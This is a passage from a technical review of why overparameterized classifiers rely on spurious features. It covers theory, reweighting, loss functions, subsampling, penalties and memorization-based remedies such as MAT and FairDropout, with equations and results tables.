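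The researchers first analyzed ordinary linear regression, without random features, and found that the minority's error could *rise* with model size when the signal was strong relative to the noise. In that model, the number of weights equals the number of inputs, so enlarging the model also makes the problem harder. With twice as many inputs as examples, the minimum-norm solution misses half of the squared signal. The researchers switched to random features, which separate model size from input dimension, partly because the linear result didn't match the experiments of Pham and colleagues. The random-features model's agreement with those experiments is therefore weaker evidence than an independent prediction would have been.

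### How a large model acts like a penalized small one

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, also use the squared loss, but their data do contain a core part and a spurious part, which are correlated. The label depends only on the core part and random noise. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious part, they replace an example's core part with that of an unrelated example, such as by putting a truck in front of the blue background from a photograph of a boat. They then compute the covariance $\mathcal{C}$ between the model's output for this composite and the original label. If the model ignores the spurious part, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero.

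Ordinary linear regression with more examples than weights passes this test. Without a penalty on large weights, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average over the label noise. The explanation is similar to the one for uniform margins. The core rule fits the data up to random errors, which are unrelated to the spurious part.

*Ridge regression* adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, and this creates a reliance on the spurious part. Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli gives its size for large datasets. With a single core feature and a single spurious feature, each of variance 1 and with correlation $\alpha$, a core coefficient of 1 reduces the formula to

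$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\alpha^2\,\tau}{(1 + \tau)^2 - \alpha^2},$$

where $\tau$ here is an effective penalty that grows with $\lambda$. A majority fraction of 0.9 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.8$. Then $\mathcal{C}$ is 0 with no penalty, 0.11 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.20 at $\tau = 0.6$, and it falls back to 0.05 at $\tau = 10$. The final drop occurs only because a heavy penalty shrinks all predictions. Relative to the core weight, the spurious weight keeps rising, toward 80% of it.

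The penalty has this effect because the model can split weight between two correlated features, and replacing a single weight of 1 with two weights of 0.5 reduces the squared norm from 1 to 0.5. This argument depends on the correlation between the features and on their variances, not on how many examples the core feature gets wrong. The dependence on variance is also why scale matters so much in the classification models.

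The researchers connect the variances to the idea that spurious features are often simpler. A background that varies in only a few ways across images concentrates its variance in a few directions, so a penalized model can use it more easily. In a test on CIFAR-10 boats and trucks, spreading the background's variance more evenly over its directions made the models rely on the background less. The researchers also prove that, given enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest average test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still increasing. Tuning the penalty for average performance therefore selects a model that relies on the spurious part.

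Overparameterization enters through random features. Theorem 2 shows that, when the number of random features is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the model makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs. Even if the large model has no explicit penalty, the equivalent ridge regression has a penalty of

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n} \cdot \frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2},$$

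where $2d$ is the number of inputs, and $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde{\mu}^2$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the activation function tanh gave a $\tilde{\lambda}$ of about 0.05 and a clearly positive $\mathcal{C}$. A nearly linear activation function gave about 0.005, and $\mathcal{C}$ was close to zero. The number of random features doesn't appear in the formula, so once a model is very large, making it larger should change little. The worst-group error in the 2020 simulations leveled off in a similar way.

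The proof is also related to memorization, although Bombari and Mondelli don't describe it in those terms. In a very large model, the similarity between two training examples is approximately their similarity in the original inputs, plus $\tilde{\mu}^2$ when an example is compared with itself. It is as if each example had a coordinate of its own, with squared length $\tilde{\mu}^2$. The model uses these coordinates to fit whatever ridge regression would get wrong, and the proof shows that the nonlinear part of the features has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

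Here the private coordinates turn an exact fit into ridge regression, just as the noise vectors in the explicit-memorization model turn a hard-margin classifier into a soft-margin one. This parallel supports the 2020 account of how a large model handles exceptions.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives the test error of each group for ridge regression with random projections. It shows that a model can amplify bias even when the two groups are the same size, so rare exceptions can't be the cause in that case. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a nonlinear model and a core rule that no linear classifier can represent. As the input dimension grows, majority accuracy approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches zero, but the proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink to zero as well.

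### Assumptions and conclusions compared

| Analysis | Core feature | Model and training | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Noisy | Max-margin, many more weights than examples | Minority error is at least two-thirds when the minority is tiny |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, geometric skew | Determines the label, but fitting more examples takes a larger norm | Max-margin on data the core features can separate | The classifier uses the spurious feature when the minority takes a much smaller norm to fit |
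| Nagarajan and colleagues, statistical skew | Determines the label | Gradient descent stopped after a finite time | Reliance on the spurious feature fades only as $1/\ln t$ |
| Puli and colleagues | Equals the label | Max-margin, possibly with fewer weights than examples; spurious feature of large scale | Minority accuracy is at most 50% when the minority is small relative to the number of noise features |
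| Maity and colleagues | None; each group follows its own rule | Squared loss, minimum-norm fit on random features | Minority error falls or stays level as an overparameterized model grows |
| Bombari and Mondelli | Determines the label apart from random noise | Squared loss, ridge regression or very large random-feature models | No reliance on the spurious part without a penalty, but large models act as if they had one |

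## Interventions that change what must be memorized

If an overparameterized model relies on a spurious feature because that leaves less to memorize, then changing how much each feature leaves to memorize should change which feature the model uses. Researchers have changed the weights on examples, the loss function, the training set, the penalty on large weights and the input. Most of them were trying to improve accuracy on rare groups, not test this hypothesis, so when a change works, there is often more than one explanation.

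### Why reweighting stops working

Reweighting increases the loss for mistakes on rare examples, but it doesn't change what a model must memorize. A photograph of a cow on sand is still only one example if it is given a weight of 20, and the model can still fit it by memorizing a single detail, such as a fence post. The hypothesis therefore predicts that reweighting will not help a model that fits all its training data, which is what Sagawa and colleagues found.

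For a linear classifier, the result follows from the definition of the minimum-norm separator, which requires every training example to reach a score of at least 1, regardless of its weight. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain this through repeated examples. Giving an example a weight of 20 has the same effect on the loss as including it 20 times in the training set, and extra copies don't affect the margin.

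The form of the loss also explains why the effect fades gradually. For a high score $u$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-u}$, and multiplying it by an example weight $\omega$ gives

$$\omega\, e^{-u} = e^{-(u - \ln \omega)}.$$

The weight thus acts like a fixed deduction of $\ln \omega$ from the score. In the cows and camels example, a cow on sand has nine times the weight of a cow on grass, so its deduction is larger by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This is a large difference at the start of training, when scores are near zero. On separable data the scores grow without limit, so the deduction eventually becomes negligible.

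Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, checked whether deep networks behave this way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relation between the weights and the predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weights but different random starting values agreed 78% of the time. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine networks per weighting, which removes some random variation.)

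The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, and when they trained the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. Under the more extreme weights, BERT took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, although researchers usually train it for three or four. Weights can therefore still matter in an ordinary training run, even if they eventually make no difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the fading effect.

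The failure of reweighting is only weak evidence for the memorization hypothesis, because it would follow from any inductive bias that depends on where the training points lie rather than on their weights. Reweighting also failed in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, which weighted whole classes and had no spurious feature. The failure does show that balancing the groups in the loss is not enough to determine which feature a large model uses.

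### Losses that keep the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies with the loss function, not with overparameterization. They replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a *polynomial* one. Above a chosen score $\beta$, their loss is

$$\ell(u) = \frac{1}{[u - (\beta - 1)]^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Once scores are large, this is nearly $1/u^\alpha$. Doubling every score then divides every example's loss by the same factor, $2^\alpha$, so the examples keep their relative influence however large the scores become. On separable data, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the direction that minimizes

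$$\sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{u_i^{\alpha}}$$

among classifiers of norm 1 that label every training example correctly, where $u_i$ is the score of example $i$. The example weights $\omega_i$ now affect the limit, and examples with larger weights tend to get larger margins.

The right weights are surprisingly large. Wang and colleagues analyze two classes, one $\tau$ times as large as the other, with many more input dimensions than examples. For $\alpha = 1$, they prove a bound on the test error when the minority class's weight is between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$, whereas the usual choice would be $\tau$.

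A rough calculation explains the cube. The classifier is a combination of the training examples, in which example $i$ has a coefficient proportional to $\omega_i/u_i^2$, where $\omega_i$ is its weight and $u_i$ is its score. When noise makes up most of each input, an example's score depends mainly on its own coefficient. So $u_i$ is proportional to $\omega_i/u_i^2$, and both the score and the coefficient are proportional to $\omega_i^{1/3}$. If one class has a tenth as many examples as the other, each of its examples needs a coefficient ten times as large for the classes to have equal influence, which requires a weight 1,000 times as large. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

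They also trained a ResNet-50 on 2% of CelebA, with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images, and kept training after it reached 100% training accuracy. Weighting the examples made little difference with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which has an exponential tail. With the polynomial loss, the weights improved accuracy on a test set with equal groups, and squaring them improved it further. Across the CelebA and CIFAR-10 experiments, the gain over reweighted cross-entropy was as much as 9%. With a suitable loss function, a model can therefore fit all its training data and still respond to group weights.

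Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail and change the score inside it. Their loss for an example with label $y$ in group $g$ is

$$\omega_{y,g} \log\!\left(1 + e^{\iota_{y,g}}\, e^{-\Delta_{y,g}\, u}\right).$$

The loss has three adjustable parts, which are an example weight $\omega$, an additive term $\iota$ and a multiplier $\Delta$. For linear classifiers on separable data, $\omega$ and $\iota$ provably have no effect in the limit. Only $\Delta$ has an effect, because it changes the score that each group must reach. If the minority's multiplier is half the majority's, the classifier must give minority examples twice the score it gives majority examples.

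A small multiplier also reduces the minority's influence at the start of training, when all scores are near zero. Kini and colleagues therefore use the additive term to offset this early in training and the multiplier to determine the final result.

This is closer to a test of the hypothesis than reweighting is, because a higher required score makes each exception more expensive to memorize. The squared-shortfall formula for the explicit-memorization model shows how. Suppose majority examples must still reach a score of 1, but minority examples must reach $\delta$. The trained classifier then minimizes

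$$w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\left[\sum_{\text{majority}} \max(0,\, 1 - m_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{minority}} \max(0,\, \delta - m_i)^2\right].$$

The table uses the earlier worked example with 50 minority examples. The figures are calculations from the formula, not results from either paper.

| Score required of the minority, $\delta$ | $w_{\text{core}}$ | $w_{\text{spu}}$ | Minority test error | Majority test error |
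| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 79% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 53% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.51 | 26% | 9% |
| about 11 | 2.8 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

The training examples are the same in every row, and so are the ones each feature misclassifies. If training only minimized the number of memorized examples, these interventions would give the classifier no reason to change. It does change, because the feature it uses depends on how much weight it needs to memorize the misclassified examples. The margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues also work by changing margins, but they push all examples toward the same score.

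### Subsampling

Subsampling discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. In CelebA, this leaves 1,387 images per group, 3.4% of the training set in total. The hypothesis predicts that a large model will benefit, because removing majority examples reduces the number of examples that the core feature misclassifies and leaves the exceptions to the spurious feature in place.

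In the synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues, the spurious rule misclassifies 300 examples in the full set, and the core rule misclassifies about 476. Subsampling leaves 150 examples per group, or 600 in total. The spurious rule still misclassifies 300 of these, but the core rule misclassifies only about 95, so a model that avoids memorization should switch to the core features.

On CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data, enlarging a model trained on the subsampled set lowered both its average and its worst-group error. Reweighting had the opposite effect on the worst group. The CelebA results compare as follows:

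| Model and training | Share of the data | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, reweighting | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large model, subsampling | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Subsampling raises average error, which was 4.6% for a large ERM model trained on all the data. Using a large model and using all the data both lower average error, but in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, low worst-group error required giving up one of them.

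The prediction was correct, but subsampling does more than reduce memorization. Once the groups are equal in size, the spurious attribute agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label. Any model that prefers predictive features would then stop using it. Reweighting also removes the correlation, but only from the loss. Since reweighting didn't help large models, the benefit of subsampling must come from changing which examples are in the training set. Byrd and Lipton saw a similar difference with classes instead of groups. Removing images of one class clearly changed a network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

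### Extreme points as a rival explanation

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit of subsampling without appealing to memorization. A max-margin classifier depends only on the outermost points of each class. A larger sample usually contains more extreme points, so a large class or group extends further and pushes the boundary toward the small one. Discarding data from the larger one makes the samples equally spread out. Reweighting can't do this, because extra weight on a point doesn't move it.

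Their simplest case has one input feature and two classes with the same distribution around opposite means, $-\mu$ for the majority and $\mu$ for the minority. The best boundary is at zero. The max-margin boundary is halfway between the highest majority point and the lowest minority point. With $p$ majority and $m$ minority examples, it moves toward the minority by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(U(p) - U(m)\big),$$

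where $U(t)$ is the distance above its mean that a draw exceeds once in $t$ tries on average.

For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, $U(100)$ is about 2.33 and $U(10{,}000)$ is about 3.72. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the boundary therefore moves by about 0.7. For a uniform distribution, both samples extend almost to the same fixed limit, so the boundary stays close to zero and subsampling doesn't help. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal groups within balanced classes, where the imbalance changes the classifier's direction. They also extend the analysis to data with many noise features and report supporting experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

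This account covers a case that the memorization hypothesis doesn't. In the example with normal distributions, the classes must be far enough apart for the single feature to separate all the training data. No example needs memorizing, yet subsampling still helps. The uniform case doesn't favor either account. The theorem makes the two classes touch without overlapping, so the feature is never wrong, and both accounts predict that subsampling won't help.

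But the effect is very small in this simple case. If the class means are 3.72 standard deviations from zero, moving the boundary by 0.7 raises the minority's error from about 0.01% to 0.13%. In general, the theory puts this error between $1/p$ and $1/m$. Such a shift could not by itself produce the worst-group errors above 60% on CelebA.

The two explanations can apply together. An animal whose outline suggests the wrong species is an extreme point along the core feature. A few mildly unclear animals only move the boundary, but if some are so unclear that they fall among the other species, no boundary based on the core feature can separate the classes, and the model has to fit those photographs by other means. Larger groups contain more examples of both kinds, so subsampling removes both problems.

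### Penalties on large weights

An *L2 penalty* adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss, as in ridge regression. A strong penalty stops the scores from growing without limit, and the model may then misclassify some training examples. The hypothesis about zero-training-error solutions no longer applies to such a model. Example weights should matter again, because they affect which training examples the model misclassifies.

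In the 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA, and from zero to 0.1 on Waterbirds and the synthetic data. Even large models then no longer reached zero training error. The effect depended on how they had trained the models:

| Training | Worst-group error of large models under a strong penalty |
| --- | --- |
| ERM | Still high |
| Reweighting | Much lower than with a weak or no penalty |
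| Subsampling | Still low |

For models with 10,000 random features, they also tried penalties from $10^{-9}$ to $10^2$. The best reweighted models on Waterbirds and the synthetic data had strong penalties and some training errors. Models with almost no penalty had the lowest average error.

These results fit the prediction, but the ERM row suggests that memorizing exceptions isn't the whole problem, since preventing it didn't help those models. A penalized ERM model, like a small one, can still rely on the spurious feature and get a few examples wrong. The training loss must also give those mistakes more weight, which reweighting does.

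A strong penalty did not remove all the harm from increasing model size. At $\lambda = 0.1$, small models still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the synthetic data. At $\lambda = 10$, large models did better than small ones on Waterbirds and the synthetic data, within the range of sizes tested.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the effect of class weights. They suggest that the penalty keeps the network away from the large-norm solutions that approach the maximum margin. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of the effect, for reasons they could not identify. Dropout, another common way to reduce overfitting, did not. It switches off random units during training but doesn't penalize large weights.

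The penalty discourages memorizing exceptions, and it also preserves the influence of example weights by limiting the size of the scores. These effects are hard to separate, so the improvement in reweighted models could come from either.

### Removing the means to memorize

To separate memorization from the other explanations, an experiment must change how easily a model can memorize exceptions without changing how well each feature predicts the label. The simulation by Bayat and colleagues comes close. The model ended up relying on the spurious feature when the inputs included random numbers unique to each example, but not without them, even though the core feature always predicted the label correctly.

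That result contradicts the idea that training favors whichever feature best predicts the labels, because the core feature was the better predictor in both conditions. Like the simulation by Holstege and colleagues, it also conflicts with the idea that training literally minimizes the number of memorized examples, which would favor the core feature.

Their Theorem 2.2 makes the comparison formal. Each input has the form

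$$x = [\,x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \epsilon\,], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\epsilon^2 I_d),$$

where $x_y$ is the core feature, $x_a$ is the spurious feature, $\gamma$ sets the spurious feature's scale, and $\epsilon$ holds $d$ example-specific details. The setup allows noise in both real features, but the proof sets $x_y = y$ and $x_a = a$ and so leaves it out. The theorem concerns logistic regression with an L2 penalty $\lambda$ that shrinks to zero as the number of examples $n$ grows, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The majority fraction must exceed 0.501. The classifier fits the training data perfectly, and its predictions on new examples depend on $\epsilon$:

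- **Without example-specific details** ($\sigma_\epsilon \to 0$), the prediction equals the label $y$ with probability approaching 1.
- **With them** ($\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above some positive value), the prediction equals the spurious attribute $a$ with probability approaching 1. This part also requires $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of majority examples.

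The stated conditions for the second part seem too weak. If $d$ is far smaller than the number of minority examples, the classifier can't use noise to raise all their scores, and the core feature is its only good option. The proof ends by applying the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires $d$ to be at least a multiple of $k \log(3n)$ for $k$ minority examples, and the minority to be less than a tenth of the data. The result is safest with those conditions added.

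A comparison of norms shows why the classifier would pass over a perfect feature. Using only the core feature takes a squared norm of 1. Using only the spurious feature takes $1/\gamma^2$, plus enough noise weight to raise each minority score from −1 to 1. When the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, the total is about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \frac{4k}{\sigma_\epsilon^2 d}.$$

For $\gamma = 5$ and $k = 100$, the total is 0.44 if the noise vectors have a squared length $\sigma_\epsilon^2 d$ of 1,000, and using the spurious feature requires the smaller norm. If their squared length is 100, the total is 4.04, and using the core feature does. In both cases, the spurious feature leaves 100 examples to memorize and the core feature leaves none, but memorizing them adds little enough norm to favor the spurious feature only when the noise vectors are longer. This supports a version of the hypothesis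 based on how much norm memorization adds, not on the number of examples memorized.

Bayat and colleagues also varied the size of the example-specific details in a regression task with no spurious feature. The target was a function of one core input plus random error, and they trained each model until its loss was below $10^{-6}$. With details of size $10^{-4}$, the model learned the true function and used the details only to fit the random errors. With details of size $10^{-3}$, it learned the function only partly and relied on the details for much of the rest. With no details, it had to fit the errors through the core input, which produced a very irregular function. Easy memorization can therefore reduce what a model learns from a core feature even without a spurious one. Removing the means to memorize can also do harm, since a model forced to fit wrong labels may distort a rule it had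 already learned.

### Memorization-aware training

Researchers can't delete the details that a network might memorize from real images and text. Bayat and colleagues instead designed *memorization-aware training* (MAT), which reduces the reward for using a spurious feature. MAT identifies likely exceptions from *held-out* predictions, which a model makes on examples it did not see in training. A model will probably mislabel an exception it has never seen, even though it would label the same example correctly after memorizing it.

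The method has five steps:

1. Train two auxiliary networks on random halves of the training set, using a method called Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM) that encourages each network to rely on spurious features.
2. Run each network on the half it did not see. This gives every training example a held-out probability for each class, $p(y^{\text{ho}} \mid x)$, with a temperature setting that controls how close these probabilities are to 0 or 1.
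3. Measure how often each held-out prediction goes with each true label. The result is a table of probabilities, $p(y \mid y^{\text{ho}})$.
4. Combine the two into a calibrated probability for each class:
$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_{y^{\text{ho}}} p(y \mid y^{\text{ho}})\, p(y^{\text{ho}} \mid x).$$
5. Train a new network, adding $\log \bar{p}(y \mid x)$ to its score for each class before computing the loss. Stop when worst-group accuracy on a validation set no longer improves.

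Suppose the auxiliary networks in the cows and camels example use only the background, which indicates the right animal 90% of the time. A cow on grass then has $\bar{p}(\text{cow}) = 0.9$, and a cow on sand has $\bar{p}(\text{cow}) = 0.1$. Before training, the new network's loss is about 0.11 on the cow on grass and 2.30 on the cow on sand.

An example's influence on the first training step is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.1 for each of the 90 majority photographs and 0.9 for each of the 10 exceptions. Each group therefore has a total influence of 9. The two groups push the weight on the background in opposite directions and cancel, so the network gains nothing at first from using the background. However, they push the weight on the animal in the same direction.

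This first step is the same as under reweighting, where exceptions would count nine times as much. The two methods may also share a limitation, because $\log \bar{p}$ is a fixed addition to the score, and Kini and colleagues show that fixed additions lose their effect in a linear classifier as scores grow. Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting scores is better than reweighting because it changes the solution that training converges to, and they demonstrate this in a two-dimensional example. But the shift in that example grows with the norm of the weights, and MAT's shift does not, so early stopping may account for part of MAT's success.

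They tested MAT on two image datasets with a ResNet-50 and two text datasets with BERT. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. Group DRO minimizes the training loss of the worst group. "XRM with Group DRO" applies it to groups inferred from the auxiliary networks' mistakes.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
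| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT | None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With group labels for validation, MAT had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on every dataset, by 4.5 to 43.3 percentage points. It also slightly exceeded Group DRO, which had group labels for training. MAT's average accuracy was about 3 to 7 points lower than ERM's on three datasets and about 1 point higher on CivilComments. Other methods did better on Waterbirds, where the best worst-group accuracy was 90.5%. The figures for Just Train Twice and XRM come from their original papers, so small differences from MAT may reflect other details of training.

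These accuracies are weak evidence about the cause, as the comparison with XRM shows. Both methods use the same auxiliary networks to find likely exceptions, but XRM uses the exceptions to define groups, while the other method shifts the scores. Without group labels, the two scored within a point of each other on three datasets, and XRM with Group DRO scored about 4 points higher on CivilComments. Most of the gain could come from identifying the exceptions and giving them more influence, which would help whether the original network had memorized them or had learned the spurious feature first.

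Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorization scores on Waterbirds with TRAK, which approximates the effect of leaving out each example. Under ERM, scores were higher for the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, than for the majority. Under MAT, minority and majority scores had similar distributions and were lower overall. Group DRO also reduced the scores somewhat, mainly for waterbirds on land.

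The hypothesis predicts lower memorization scores, but almost any successful remedy would lower them. A network that recognizes a waterbird by its shape can classify a photograph of one on land without having trained on it, so leaving that photograph out of training makes little difference. The drop in memorization may have caused the network to learn the bird's shape, or it may have resulted from that learning, and the scores of fully trained networks would look the same in both cases.

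## Measurements of memorization inside trained networks

In the explicit-memorization model, the noise features have their own weights, so we can see which examples the classifier has memorized. A deep network has no separate noise weights, so researchers have instead retrained networks without certain examples, switched off individual units, or replaced the last layer, and checked which predictions changed.

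### Memorization scores on ordinary datasets

Feldman and Zhang estimated memorization scores on three datasets with no designated spurious feature. They trained 4,000 networks on each of MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet. They scored each CIFAR-100 image by comparing about 2,800 networks trained on it with about 1,200 trained without it.

High memorization scores were common on the two photograph datasets. About 32% of ImageNet training images scored at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near zero were typical of their class. Networks with different architectures memorized largely the same images.

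Memorizing these images improved accuracy on new ones. Removing the high-scoring 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. Feldman had earlier explained this with a *long-tail* theory, in which many kinds of image are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each. A model can't distinguish a useful rare example from a mistake, so it has to memorize both to do well on rare kinds.

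To test the theory, the researchers looked for pairs in which training on one memorized image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. Removing the training images in the pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that drop came from the 888 images. The strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but in most pairs the effect was weaker and the two images only looked alike.

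The linear proof assumes that fitting an example through its noise doesn't help with new examples. This may not hold for real photographs, since memorizing one waterbird in a forest might help with a similar bird in a similar forest. A high memorization score on a minority example therefore doesn't show that the network fit it through useless details. Feldman and Zhang also warn that limiting memorization will harm underrepresented groups most.

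### Switching off parts of a network

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of a network that memorize minority examples. The team trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM. They then picked a few channels, either those with the largest weights or those where the loss on a group had the largest gradient, set them to zero, and measured the change in each group's training accuracy.

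With the gradient method, removing up to three channels changed accuracy by at most 2.15 percentage points in the majority groups and by as much as 11.96 in the minority groups. The table shows the changes from removing the channels with the largest weights.

| Channels removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 4.90 | 3.57 |
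| 3 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 1.63 | 10.72 |
| 5 | 3.70 | 1.26 | 20.72 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 4.06 | 1.42 | 20.01 | 9.07 |

The figures for waterbirds on land come from only 56 images, so a change of 10.72 points is about six images. On CelebA, removing one to three channels changed training accuracy by 9 to 10 points for blond men and by 0.2 to 5.3 points for the other groups. The influential channels were spread over many layers, including early ones.

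These differences could arise without memorization. The background pushes minority examples toward the wrong label, so the network probably classifies many of them by a narrow margin, and almost any disturbance would change more of their predictions than those of majority examples. Comparing training and test accuracy gives better evidence. Removing the three channels with the largest weights changed training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points, but test accuracy by only 0.3 points. If those channels recognized waterbirds in general, test accuracy should have changed too. For landbirds on water, however, the same removal changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy.

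These networks were also far from fitting their training data. Before any removal, accuracy on landbirds on water was 47.8% in training and 35.7% at test time, and accuracy on waterbirds on land was 69.6% and 57.0%. In both minority groups, the training error rate was therefore more than two-thirds of the test error rate, and the network had not memorized the training examples it misclassified. The hypothesis is about solutions with zero training error, so it doesn't cover these networks.

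In a second experiment, You and colleagues tried to stop networks from depending on these few units. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly made a copy of the network without the top 0.01% of its units. They fed one altered version of each image to the full network and another to the copy, and trained the two to produce similar internal features. They also trained the full network on the labels with a squared loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over ten runs. ViT-Small is a small vision transformer.

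| Network and dataset | ERM | Fine-tuned, units chosen by gradient | Fine-tuned, units chosen by weight size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

You and colleagues interpret these gains as evidence that memorization plays a causal role, but the fine-tuning changed several things at once. When they used cross-entropy instead of the squared loss, the ResNet-50's gain on Waterbirds fell from 16.9 points to 7.3 with 0.01% of the units removed, and from 15.9 to 13.2 with 0.1% removed. The squared loss discourages very large scores, like the margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues. Running the same fine-tuning without removing any units would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the removal.

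### Giving memorization its own units

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, measured how many channels support each prediction. They took a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA and sampled 100 blond men and 100 faces from other groups. For each face, they removed channels one at a time, choosing those that most affected its prediction while least affecting predictions on a random batch, until the predicted hair color flipped. Blond men needed considerably fewer removals. Memorization could explain this, but so could predictions that were already close to the decision boundary. In about 75% of cases, though, removing the channels they had found for a blond man improved worst-group accuracy on the test set.

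They then trained networks with *example-tied dropout*, which Maini and colleagues designed for data with wrong labels. It adds a layer that divides the units before it into two kinds. *Generalizing* units are active for every example. Each training example also gets its own fixed, random selection of *memorizing* units, and the other memorizing units output zero for that example. At test time, all the memorizing units are off. The network is meant to store the peculiarities of each example in units that it won't use on new inputs.

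On CelebA, Nanfack and Belilovsky designated a fifth of a network's units as generalizing and assigned each face a fifth of the remaining units for memorization. With the memorizing units on, worst-group test accuracy was about 45%, similar to that of a network trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM). Turning those units off in the same network raised it to about 80%.

The linear proof doesn't predict this improvement. In that model, the noise weights hardly affect the score of a new example, so removing them would barely change the minority's test error. The memorizing units in FairDropout must have had a large effect on new faces. Each was active for a fifth of the training set, or about 32,500 faces, so it could easily have learned a common pattern such as gender. Nanfack and Belilovsky describe the method as directing spurious features to particular neurons. The gain could therefore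 come from removing memorized details, removing the spurious feature, or both.

Having fewer active units might also help. When each face was assigned a tenth of the memorizing units, raising the share of generalizing units from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 71.7% to 56.1%.

Nanfack and Belilovsky also tested FairDropout on five datasets without using group labels for training or validation. MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays, with race and gender as the spurious attributes. FairDropout beat ERM on worst-group accuracy by 2 to 4 points on MetaShift, MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, and by more on CelebA and Waterbirds. The table compares FairDropout with retraining only a network's last layer on held-out data with balanced classes.

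| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MetaShift | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairDropout | 75.6% | 77.8% | 85.9% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
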